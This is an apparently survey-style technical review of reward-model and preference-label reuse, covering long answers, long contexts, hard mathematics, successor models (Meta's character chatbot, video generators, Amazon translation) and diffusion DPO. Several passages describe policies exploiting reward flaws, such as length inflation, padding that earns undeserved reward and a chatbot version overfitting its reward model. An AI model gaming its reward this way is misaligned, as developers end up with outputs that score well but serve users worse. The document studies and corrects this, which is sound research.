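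Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, point out that generators that animate images often lose movement during ordinary fine-tuning on example videos, before any reward is involved. They also found that a reward based on motion can itself favor stillness. They considered the quantity

$$\delta = \frac{\partial I}{\partial t} + u\cdot\nabla I$$

where $I$ is the brightness at each point and $u$ is the estimated velocity there. If an object moves without changing brightness, $\delta$ is zero, so a large value can indicate flicker or distortion. But $\delta$ is also zero when nothing moves, and minimizing it directly produced blurry, static videos. Real videos have some nonzero $\delta$ because of changing light and camera noise. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to recognize the patterns of $\delta$ found in real videos, and a second one to recognize realistic paths of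 points tracked over the whole clip.

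## Do judgments of short or easy answers hold for long or hard ones?

Public preference sets such as Anthropic Helpful and HelpSteer3 contain mostly short answers. Developers reuse such labels for models that write reports, read whole books and solve olympiad problems. These tasks can differ from the labeled ones in three ways. A longer answer gives the reward model more text to judge. A longer input, such as a user's document, gives it more to check the answer against, even if the answer is short. A harder question makes a wrong answer harder to recognize, though the input and answer may be no longer.

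### Longer answers

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on answers to open-ended questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematics. More than 15 language models wrote the answers, and the preferred ones average 3,208 tokens. In mathematics, the reward model must prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one, so guessing scores 50%. For the other four subjects, GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that one answer beat three others. A reward model gets credit only if it ranks that answer above all three, so guessing scores 25%.

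The benchmark therefore measures agreement with AI judges, whose verdicts depend on how they are asked to judge. When GPT-4o saw all four answers at once, it picked the official winner only 47–60% of the time on the four subjects it had helped to label.

The researchers compared scoring classifiers, which output a number for each answer, with generative reward models, which write their verdicts as text. The best overall score, 74.9%, came from a scoring classifier with only 3 billion parameters. In mathematics, most classifiers got about 70%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason in writing before it chooses, got 90.2%.

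Huang and colleagues conclude that reward models do much worse on long answers, but their results only weakly support this. The 22 leading models average 70.2% on the new benchmark and 71.8% on RewardBench 2, an earlier test with shorter answers. The two tests also differ in their prompts and labels.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence about reusing labels. The researchers made 30,000 preference pairs with much the same AI procedure, divided them into four groups by length, and trained scoring classifiers and generative reward models on each group. The scoring classifiers were about equally accurate on the benchmark whichever group they were trained on, while the generative reward models tended to do better after training on longer answers. So a developer who has only pairs of short answers has reason to train a scoring classifier, except perhaps for mathematics.

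However, AI judges labelled all four groups by the same standard. The experiment shows that a classifier can apply a standard learned from short answers to long ones, but it doesn't show that people keep to one standard. Listeners, for instance, gave less credit for length than readers did.

Huang and colleagues also hid false or harmful statements in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and put harmless counterparts in the same places in the preferred versions. GPT-4o missed more of them in longer answers, especially those in the middle. A scoring classifier was less affected by length, but it detected errors near the end better than earlier ones. Longer answers had more planted statements, one per thousand tokens, so this result doesn't show that the classifier would detect a single error in a long answer.

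Judges can also fail when the format changes. Skywork-Critic, an 8-billion-parameter generative judge trained to compare two answers, gave an invalid response to 69% of the sets of four answers.

### Longer inputs

In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) lengthened the material the answers were based on, up to 128,000 tokens, without changing the answers' role. On questions about a single document, one generative reward model with 70 billion parameters was almost always right when the context was under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four models in this test were right less than 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing between two answers.

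That test covered only two scenarios from the researchers' benchmark, which has seven kinds of task, including summaries, code and safety. The table shows percentage accuracy on pairs before and after training with their method.

| Reward model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 59.7 | 44.5 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
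| Con-J-7B | 65.4 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Con-J-7B, trained | 65.4 | 55.4 | 54.8 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 44.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 60.3 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 64.7 | 87.0 |

A model that guessed would score about 50%, so guessing doesn't explain a score of 0.8%. Tang and colleagues found that models stopped following the required format, ignored the document, or wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts. Con-J was also built for at most 32,000 tokens.

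The mix of examples changes from column to column along with the length. In the benchmark as a whole, safety and summaries make up 60% of the examples at 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens there are no safety examples, and questions about a single document are the largest group. This may help explain why Qwen2.5-72B improves with length.

The training method uses inherited labels. Even strong models judge poorly with very long contexts, so the researchers first cut each document down to the passages needed for the verdict and had a strong model judge the answers from those. They then put the discarded passages back and kept the verdict. The label is still correct if the discarded text is irrelevant, but it would be wrong if a discarded passage contradicted the winning answer. In a second stage, the reward model learned to prefer explanations that matched their verdicts.

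With training, average accuracy across the six lengths rose from 30.7% to 58.4% for Con-J and from 38.4% to 62.1% for Qwen3-8B. Much of the gain may come from the models giving usable verdicts more often, since the trained Con-J's accuracy is still close to chance between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens. On ordinary short comparisons, Con-J's accuracy barely changed, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 81.5% to 78.1%.

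Scoring classifiers, which can't make text-formatting errors, again needed less long-context training. On the full benchmark, which also includes rankings of two to four answers, two of them scored 47.6% and 50.1% before this training, while the best generative model scored 43.9% after it. Training raised the classifiers' scores by only two to three points.

To test whether this affected a policy, Tang and colleagues used reward models to choose the better of two outputs for each of 4,000 long prompts, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the chosen outputs. Its score on a test of long-context tasks fell from 34.97 to 34.56 when the original Con-J made the choices and rose to 35.90 when the trained version did. The differences are small, but the original, short-context reward model gave no benefit.

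### Harder questions

It makes sense to reuse labels for hard problems because even experts struggle to judge the answers. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step in AI-written solutions, with reference solutions to help them. The first three annotators all agreed on 67% of the flawed solutions the researchers kept for grade-school problems, but only 48% of those they kept for the hardest olympiad set.

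Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried to avoid needing labels on hard problems. They used competition problems graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 5 and trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution, on levels 1 to 3 only. These models then scored solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. The standard for a valid step is the same at every level, so the only question is whether the reward models can still recognize one in harder problems.

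Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions and weighted each one's vote by its reward. This produced better answers than a simple majority vote, with a larger advantage on hard problems. In a similar programming test, a reward model trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs. It picked a correct one for 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 3.3% for a single sample and 18.3% for perfect selection.

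Training a policy on the reward produced smaller gains. The table shows the percentage of test problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved. Humans labeled each step in PRM800K, while an automatic method produced the labels for MetaMath.

| Data | Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | starting model | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| | easy problems, final answers only | 42.0 | 14.1 |
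| | all problems, with the easy-trained reward | 45.4 | 14.9 |
| MetaMath | starting model | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| | easy problems, final answers only | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| | all problems, with the easy-trained reward | 53.8 | 16.0 |
| | the same reward, with repeated rounds of DPO | 49.6 | 10.7 |

The test has 262 hard problems, so the rise from 12.2% to 14.9% means seven more problems solved, and the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% means three more. Either rise could be due to chance. The repeated rounds of DPO resulted in eleven fewer problems solved.

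Later tests used harder problems. Zheng and colleagues scored reward models by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

| Reward model | Step labels | Grade school | Competition (MATH) | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | automatic | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral | automatic | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 |
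| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM800K | human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The model trained on human labels did best at every level, but it lost as many points as Math-Shepherd from the first column to the last, and its base model may explain part of its lead. The automatic method judges a step by how often it leads to the right final answer. This becomes less reliable as problems get harder, because more of the solutions with a correct final answer contain a wrong step. That share rose from 3.5% in grade-school problems to 51.8% in Omni-MATH.

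Training on moderately hard problems can still help with harder ones. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a small reward model trained only on MATH that outperformed another of the same size on both olympiad sets, even though the other had a newer base model.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which had scored 78.3 at finding the first error in ProcessBench, scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and GPT-5 scored 69.7. The weaker judges failed by marking nearly every step correct. Difficulty is only part of the reason for the drop. Most of these problems also required open-ended solutions such as proofs, stronger models wrote the solutions, and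 the graders also rejected steps that lacked sufficient justification.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found the opposite failure. AI judges rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder, but their ability to catch wrong ones did not change consistently. The judges often worked out their own answer for comparison, and that answer was wrong more often on hard problems. The two results may be compatible, since a judge that has reached a wrong answer may reject correct solutions, while a judge that can't follow a proof may miss its errors.

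Findings are also mixed for models that answer questions rather than score answers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that training on easy data recovered 70–100% of the benefit of training on hard data, though the benefit may shrink when the difference in difficulty is large. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports much more limited transfer, strongest between neighboring levels. This suggests using labels from problems just below the target difficulty.

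All these studies rely on hard problems whose answers somebody could check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers tasks for which human feedback is unreliable, such as some alignment research. Developers might train on easier tasks and hope for transfer, but their judgment of whether it had worked would be only as reliable as their evaluations.

### How a preference for length carries over

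*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews research showing that longer answers are over-represented among the winners in preference data, and that training on the resulting rewards greatly amplifies this tendency. This can happen even if every label on a short answer is correct.

Suppose extra detail is worth 0.1 points per 100 tokens up to 500 tokens, and nothing after that. Between two otherwise equal answers of 200 and 400 tokens, people prefer the longer one 55% of the time. A reward model that learns a constant value per token from such pairs will fit them well. But it will also score a 2,000-token answer one point higher than an equally good 1,000-token one, and predict that people prefer the longer answer 73% of the time instead of the true 50%.

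Adding more short pairs wouldn't correct this. If raters also took length as a sign of effort, the labels on the short pairs would contain a systematic error too.

Removing the preference for length would fix the long pairs in this example but spoil the short ones, where people do want the detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar result from a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues. Two corrections weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall preference accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators favored the longer answer.

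A more precise test changes an answer's length without changing its correctness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with grade-school mathematics, where a correct solution can be a few words or several hundred. Under its criterion, a reward model's scores may depend on length in general, but verbosity alone must not make it score a wrong answer above a right one.

### Good rankings and optimized answers

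Long-form RewardBench can't show whether a reward model favors length for its own sake, because the preferred answers are longer on average in all five subjects. In writing, for example, they average 2,779 tokens and the rejected ones 2,090. Huang and colleagues point out that long tasks often call for more detail, but a reward model that favors length regardless of quality would also score higher because of this pattern.

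Even a benchmark with balanced lengths would test only the answers in it, while training moves a policy towards whatever answers score highest. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains padding that adds an undeserved point to its reward. Such answers would appear in about 0.2% of randomly drawn pairs, so they could hardly affect preference accuracy. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under the KL penalty would produce them 96% of the time.

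Selecting answers can expose the same weakness on a smaller scale. Sun and colleagues got better results from weighted votes than from taking the highest-scoring solution, and suggested over-optimization as a possible reason.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning with a length-biased reward doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the researchers rescaled the rewards to discourage needless length, the average was 1,178 tokens and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Across their tests, this method improved chat quality at least about as much as ordinary training, so most of the added text was unnecessary.

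## Do judgments of an older model's outputs hold for its successors?

Developers replace their generating models every few months. They can still use the old preference labels to train a reward model that scores the new model's outputs, or they can train the new model directly on the old pairs. At Meta, reward models trained only on older outputs lost much of their accuracy on newer ones, and the same happened in some cases with newer video generators. Training directly on old pairs has sometimes worked well, even when the new model could already produce better outputs than either one in the pair.

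### A chatbot with a new version every few weeks

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 successive versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. For static pairs, they read an existing conversation and judged two final replies. For interactive pairs, they chatted with the character and judged two replies at each turn. Whenever a new batch of pairs arrived, Meta trained a reward model on all the pairs collected so far. The table shows percent preference accuracy on four batches from 2024, with static pairs first and interactive second.

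| Trained on pairs up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| 18 October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| 18 November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| 29 December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

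The September model's accuracy on static pairs fell from 72.5% on its own batch to between 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three. On interactive pairs, it fell from 60.8% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Almost all of the loss appeared by the October batch, less than four weeks later.

The size of the drop is uncertain because Nie and colleagues don't state whether they kept the own-batch test pairs out of training. They say they keep separate conversations for training and for comparing versions of the chatbot, but this doesn't clearly cover the table. If the tests included training pairs, the own-batch scores are too high. One reason to suspect this is that adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points, whereas training raised accuracy on held-out pairs by at most 6 points in a separate experiment for which the researchers did split the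 data. That experiment used only a subset of pairs, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The scores on later batches don't have this problem, and they are low regardless of the correct own-batch figure.

The batches also differ in more than the chatbot's version. Users had new conversations, and Meta added image generation to the product in September. The replies in a pair could come from any model in a pool, or from a model prompted to rewrite a reply. The table therefore shows how fast a reward model went out of date in production, but not how much of that was due to the new chatbot's replies.

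The December model scored 74.2% on September's static pairs, slightly above the September model, so adding new batches did not reduce accuracy on old ones. This suggests that the old and new labels follow compatible standards, since one model could fit both. In the bound for distribution shift, that would mean a small $\lambda$ (the error of the best single rule) and a large divergence. Nie and colleagues credit their annotation guidelines, which they changed as little as possible. The result doesn't mean that new labels can replace old ones, because the December model had trained on September's pairs too.

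They also asked whether it helps to collect several labels per pair. Three annotators judged each pair, and the researchers trained one reward model on only the pairs with a unanimous verdict and another on one randomly chosen label for every pair. On unanimous test pairs, the two models scored 70.9% and 71.0%, compared with 66.8% for a baseline without this training. On test pairs with a single random label, they scored 59.0% and 60.2%, and the baseline scored 59.0%. Single labels were good enough for training, as the theory of random errors predicts, but the improvement nearly disappeared when the researchers used them for testing. A developer who checks an old reward model against one new label per pair could therefore miss a real change.

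### The failure of version 12

Before each release, Meta measured how often its reward models preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's. It then tested the new version on users for a week. The test measured engagement breadth, based on how regularly people used the chatbot, and engagement depth, the amount of use among those who used it.

Version 12, released in November 2024, had a reward win rate of 70.7% on user traffic, the highest of any version. Yet breadth was flat (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%). On conversations from internal testers, the reward win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had overfitted to the user traffic used to build the reward model and was producing outputs that the model scored unreliably, but they report no experiment that isolates this cause.

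They then set a limit of 65% on the reward win rate and write that later versions stayed within it. But by their own figures, version 14 had a win rate of 68.1%, and it was one of the most successful releases, with depth up 11.2%. Version 11 had reached 66.5%, with depth up 18.2%. So a high win rate doesn't distinguish the failure from the successes very well. Versions 11 and 14 also won on internal conversations (63.7% and 57.3%), so the gap between the two kinds of traffic is a better way to distinguish them, though this is based on a single failure.

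Prompts go out of date as well. In another user test, Meta trained two copies of the same chatbot, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on the latest version's conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. A conversation contains the chatbot's own earlier replies, so an old conversation puts the new chatbot in situations it would no longer create.

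### Judgments of older video generators

Public collections of video judgments mostly contain clips from generators that predate Sora, which OpenAI announced in early 2024. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose not to train their reward model, VideoReward (also known as VideoAlign), on those collections. The older clips were short and low-resolution, with many visible faults. The researchers argued that a reward model trained on them might miss fine detail and long movements, and might penalize too heavily the glitches that newer generators already avoided.

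They instead had annotators judge 182,000 new pairs of videos from 12 generators. Six of the 12 predate Sora, and these older generators supplied about 18% of the videos in the pairs, by the paper's counts.

The researchers then compared VideoReward with three existing reward models on two benchmarks. GenAI-Bench has clips of 2 to 2.5 seconds, mostly from older generators. VideoGen-RewardBench has clips of 4 to 6 seconds from 12 newer generators. The table shows preference accuracy, excluding ties.

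| Reward model | Mostly learned from | Older generators | Newer generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | older generators, 1–3 second clips | 71.7% | 50.2% |
| LiFT | older generators, 6-second clips | 58.4% | 57.3% |
| VisionReward | older generators | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| VideoReward | newer generators | 72.9% | 73.6% |

VideoScore did well on older clips and no better than chance on newer ones, much as it had in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Unlike VideoReward, which learns by comparing two videos, VideoScore learns to predict ratings of single videos. That difference probably explains little of its poor result on newer clips, because Liu and colleagues trained a version of their own model to predict ratings and it still scored 70.2% on those clips.

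VisionReward lost only about five points, so judgments of old clips don't always become useless. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the better detail and smoother motion of newer clips. VideoReward's lead on newer clips may be partly due to the benchmark, which the same team built and had annotated in a similar way to VideoReward's training data.

VideoReward also matched the other models on older clips, which suggests that judgments of newer outputs transfer to older ones better than the reverse. A reward model trained on good videos has to learn small differences, and may then recognize gross faults easily. The evidence is limited because some of VideoReward's training videos came from old generators.

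### Corrections of an older translation system

Amazon's translation service has a similar problem with written corrections. Human editors correct a machine translation system's output, and each correction yields a preference pair in which the corrected translation is preferred to the raw one. When Amazon replaces the system with a stronger one, the new system's translations may already be better than the old corrections. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) calls such preferences stale.

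Their definition compares translations on qualities such as accuracy, style and fluency. A preference set is stale for a model if, in a non-negligible share of its examples, the old winner is better than the model's own translation on a few qualities and worse on all the others. The model can still learn something from such a pair, but the old winner as a whole is a bad example to copy.

Editors change only what they must, so their corrections stay close to the old system's wording. Among 24,220 English–Hindi examples, 55% of corrections were closer to the old system's translation and 24% were closer to the new model's.

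DPO can make a new model worse on these pairs because its loss depends only on the difference between the implicit reward of the correction, $r_w$, and that of the old translation, $r_l$. Raising $r_w$ by one point reduces the loss as much as lowering $r_l$ by one point. But raising $r_w$ makes the model more likely to write the correction, which may be worse than what the model would have written anyway.

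StalePO replaces the DPO loss with

$$\sigma(\tilde r_w) - \sigma(\tilde r_w - \tilde r_l) + \gamma\,\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi(y_b \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_b$ is a translation that the new model wrote before this training, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the last term.

The first two terms tend to make both old translations less likely, especially the loser. At $\tilde r_w = 0$ and $\tilde r_l = -1$, for example, the loss falls by about 0.05 for each point taken off $\tilde r_w$ and by about 0.20 for each point taken off $\tilde r_l$. But at $\tilde r_w = -2$ and $\tilde r_l = -3$, the two terms push to make the correction more likely.

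The last term is zero unless training makes the model's own translation less likely than it was at the start, in which case the term pushes that probability back up. No other term in the loss preserves what the model already does well.

The third component is a penalty for each token, which is why the rewards carry a tilde:

$$\tilde r = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \eta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)_t\right)$$

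The log-ratio covers the whole sentence, so a rise at one word can cancel a fall at another. The sum compares the model's full set of next-token probabilities with the original ones at every position $t$, where changes can't cancel. The researchers added this sum to stop the model from concentrating its probability on a few words.

They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on English–Hindi corrections they had filtered for modernized style and better punctuation. An AI judge then applied seven pass-or-fail checks to 5,000 translated segments. The table shows changes from the untrained model in percentage points.

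| Training | Passed all seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Downward push alone | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| Downward push and anchor | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 |
| StalePO (all three parts) | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |

Professional translators checked 2,000 of the segments and found a similar gain of 13.8 points, with accuracy down 3.5. Most of the accuracy loss came from short passages that the model left untranslated. On English–Turkish, where the researchers did not filter the corrections, StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2. No human translators checked the Turkish results.

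Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that StalePO needs all three parts, although two of them already produced half the gain. They trained each method once, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs. Amazon doesn't disclose the pass rates themselves, so it's hard to tell how much a gain of 14.9 points matters. A translation fails the overall check whether its meaning is wrong or a comma is misplaced, so the rise in that score doesn't show whether the gain in style was worth the loss of accuracy.

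The old corrections also made the automatic metrics misleading. BLEU, a common score for translations, counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. With the old corrections as references, the model that imitated them scored 45.8, the untrained model 37.4, and StalePO 36.4, the lowest of all the methods.

### When weaker outputs are enough

Other experiments with DPO showed that old or weak outputs can improve a stronger model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the improvement depends much more on the difference in quality between the two outputs in a pair (the "delta") than on how good either output is.

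In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback all answers from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Training it to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. The gain is small, but it came from inherited labels on answers that were worse than the model's own.

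An artificial experiment shows how this can happen. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After it was trained to imitate answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. But after DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. DPO had trained it to favor more headings, with no limit on the number. The same process would exaggerate a flaw if the older model's preferred answers had slightly more of it than its rejected ones.

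The largest test used Tülu 3, an openly documented chatbot model. Its developers had made their preference pairs with models of up to 72 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Geng and colleagues replaced these pairs and judgments with answers from two small Qwen 2.5 models, always labelling the larger model's answer as the winner. GPT-4o's judgments matched 80.5% of these labels. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks.

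| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the winners | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data. However, Qwen 3B is weak only on average. It scored 63.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems on which the starting model scored 31.2, so the starting model could learn directly from its answers. The pair with Qwen 1.5B is a clearer test, because that model scored lower than the starting model on grade-school mathematics (66.2 against 76.0). Training on its answers still raised the starting model's score to 79.8.

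A larger delta helped up to about 0.55 points on a five-point quality scale, but made no difference beyond that. Training on some pairs of strong models did harm. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell when it was trained to prefer Qwen 72B's answers to those of Qwen 32B or 14B. During this training, the model became less likely to produce either answer in a pair, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it was unlearning good behavior.

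They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Preference training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. A small step of this kind improves the student if

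$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\ e_c-e_r\rangle > 0$$

where $e$ is the part of a model's direction that has nothing to do with the truth, in other words its errors. Take a student that is right about 80% of the time ($\alpha_0 = 0.8$) and teachers that are right about 70% and 60% of the time (0.6 and 0.3). The first term is then 0.108, so the student improves as long as the overlap between its errors and the difference in the teachers' errors stays below 0.135. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors hardly overlap, so most pairs of teachers satisfy the condition.

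When both teachers make an error equally often, it cancels out of the difference. The risk comes from errors that are more common among the winners and that the student shares. The proof assumes such overlap is rare, but successive versions of one company's model usually learn from similar data, so their errors may well be related.

Later results are mixed. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested small models. Training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on pairs from two Qwen3 models (4B preferred over 0.6B) raised its average score by only 0.15 points, compared with 3.18 for an existing mixed preference set. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, describes updating an older preference set by having better models write the answers. This brought no improvement until the developers also made sure that the winner and the loser differed enough in quality. Combining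 these pairs with pairs from a strong and a weak model brought complementary gains, but training on too many of the strong-weak pairs made the model worse.

### Old answers or the model's own

A developer can have the new model write its own answers and collect judgments on those, instead of reusing answers from other models. Researchers call the result on-policy data. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches, using prompts from UltraFeedback with either the dataset's existing answers or answers from the model in training. One small reward model labelled all the pairs, so the standard of judgment was the same for both. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers, adjusted for length.

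| Starting model | Before training | Existing answers | Own answers | Existing, then existing | Existing, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 27.8% | 40.6% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.9% |

Llama-3 gained most from its own answers. Zephyr, which had received no preference training, gained more from the existing answers at first and more from its own in the second round. Phi-2 barely changed, and its differences may be noise. Sun, Li and colleagues explain these results by two stages of training. In the first, a model needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and its own are too similar. In the second, it already writes mostly good answers and needs comparisons among those, which the existing pairs don't supply.

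Developers who collect new labels in every round must also decide whether to keep the old ones. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of collecting preferences, training a reward model and training a policy, using a larger reward model in place of human annotators. Reward models trained on the pairs from all rounds led to better policies than those trained on only the latest pairs. Much of the advantage may come from quantity, since the pooled set was four times as large by the fourth round, and a constant-size sample drawn from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest pairs. Most of the methods they tested improved little after the third round.

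*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to update a reward model without new labels. As the policy changes, the reward model is retrained on the old pairs, with more weight on answers the current policy is more likely to write. The method improved results on summaries and chat. It requires the probability the original model gave each answer, which developers often don't have for public preference sets. It also can't add comparisons that are missing from the old pairs.

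### Why the results differ

The reward models at Meta and in the video tests had to rank new outputs against one another. A reward model that learned mainly to spot flicker is little help in ranking two videos that have none. DPO on old pairs doesn't require scoring the new model's outputs. It only needs the winners to differ from the losers in some way that also leads to better answers from the new model.

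Whether old pairs contain such a difference depends on what the new model still does badly. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, the models that produced the winners were better at many things than the models that produced the losers, and the starting model could still improve at most of them. An old translation correction often fixes an error that the new system no longer makes, so much of the difference between winner and loser is irrelevant to the new system. This may be why ordinary DPO produced no improvement on Amazon's data. However, no study has tested both kinds of pair on the same task, and the experiments also differed in how they updated the model.

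It also helped that both Sun, Li and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues each used one unchanging reward model as the judge, so their old labels could never become wrong. Real users' preferences may change. *Controllable AI* (2026) cites research on preferences that drift over time, in which giving old labels exponentially less weight kept the loss within a proven limit while standard DPO got worse. The same discount would waste correct labels where the outputs have changed but people's standards have not. Meta's annotators followed nearly constant guidelines, and Meta trained its reward models on every old batch without losing accuracy on the new ones.

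## Does a judgment of the whole hold for its parts?

So far, labels have passed from one complete output to another. A label can also pass from a finished picture, video or solution to its steps or segments, whether or not it fits each one. Generators often improve even when developers copy the label to every part. More precise labels usually improve them further, although some of that gain comes from other changes researchers made at the same time.

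### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, learns by restoring damaged pictures. Developers mix a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly one (a clean picture) to nearly zero (pure noise). A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to guess the noise in the mixture. Removing its guess gives an estimate of the finished picture:

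$$\hat x_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta\Big)$$

The generator starts from pure noise. At each step it estimates the finished picture, moves part of the way towards it and, in most of the experiments below, adds a little fresh noise. It typically takes 20 steps. The first steps set the layout and the last ones fill in texture.

### One label for every step

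To apply DPO directly to a finished picture, a developer would need the probability that the generator produces it, which means adding up every path from noise to the result. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on one noise level at a time instead. It adds noise to both labelled pictures and measures how well the network guesses that noise. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025), in *DenseDPO*, give its loss as

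$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega(t)\big[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

Here $e$ is the squared error of the guess, $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and the loser, $T$ is the number of steps and $\omega(t)$ is a weight. The loss falls when the network gets better than its starting version at restoring the winner, or worse at restoring the loser. Training picks $t$ at random and uses the same winner and loser at every $t$.

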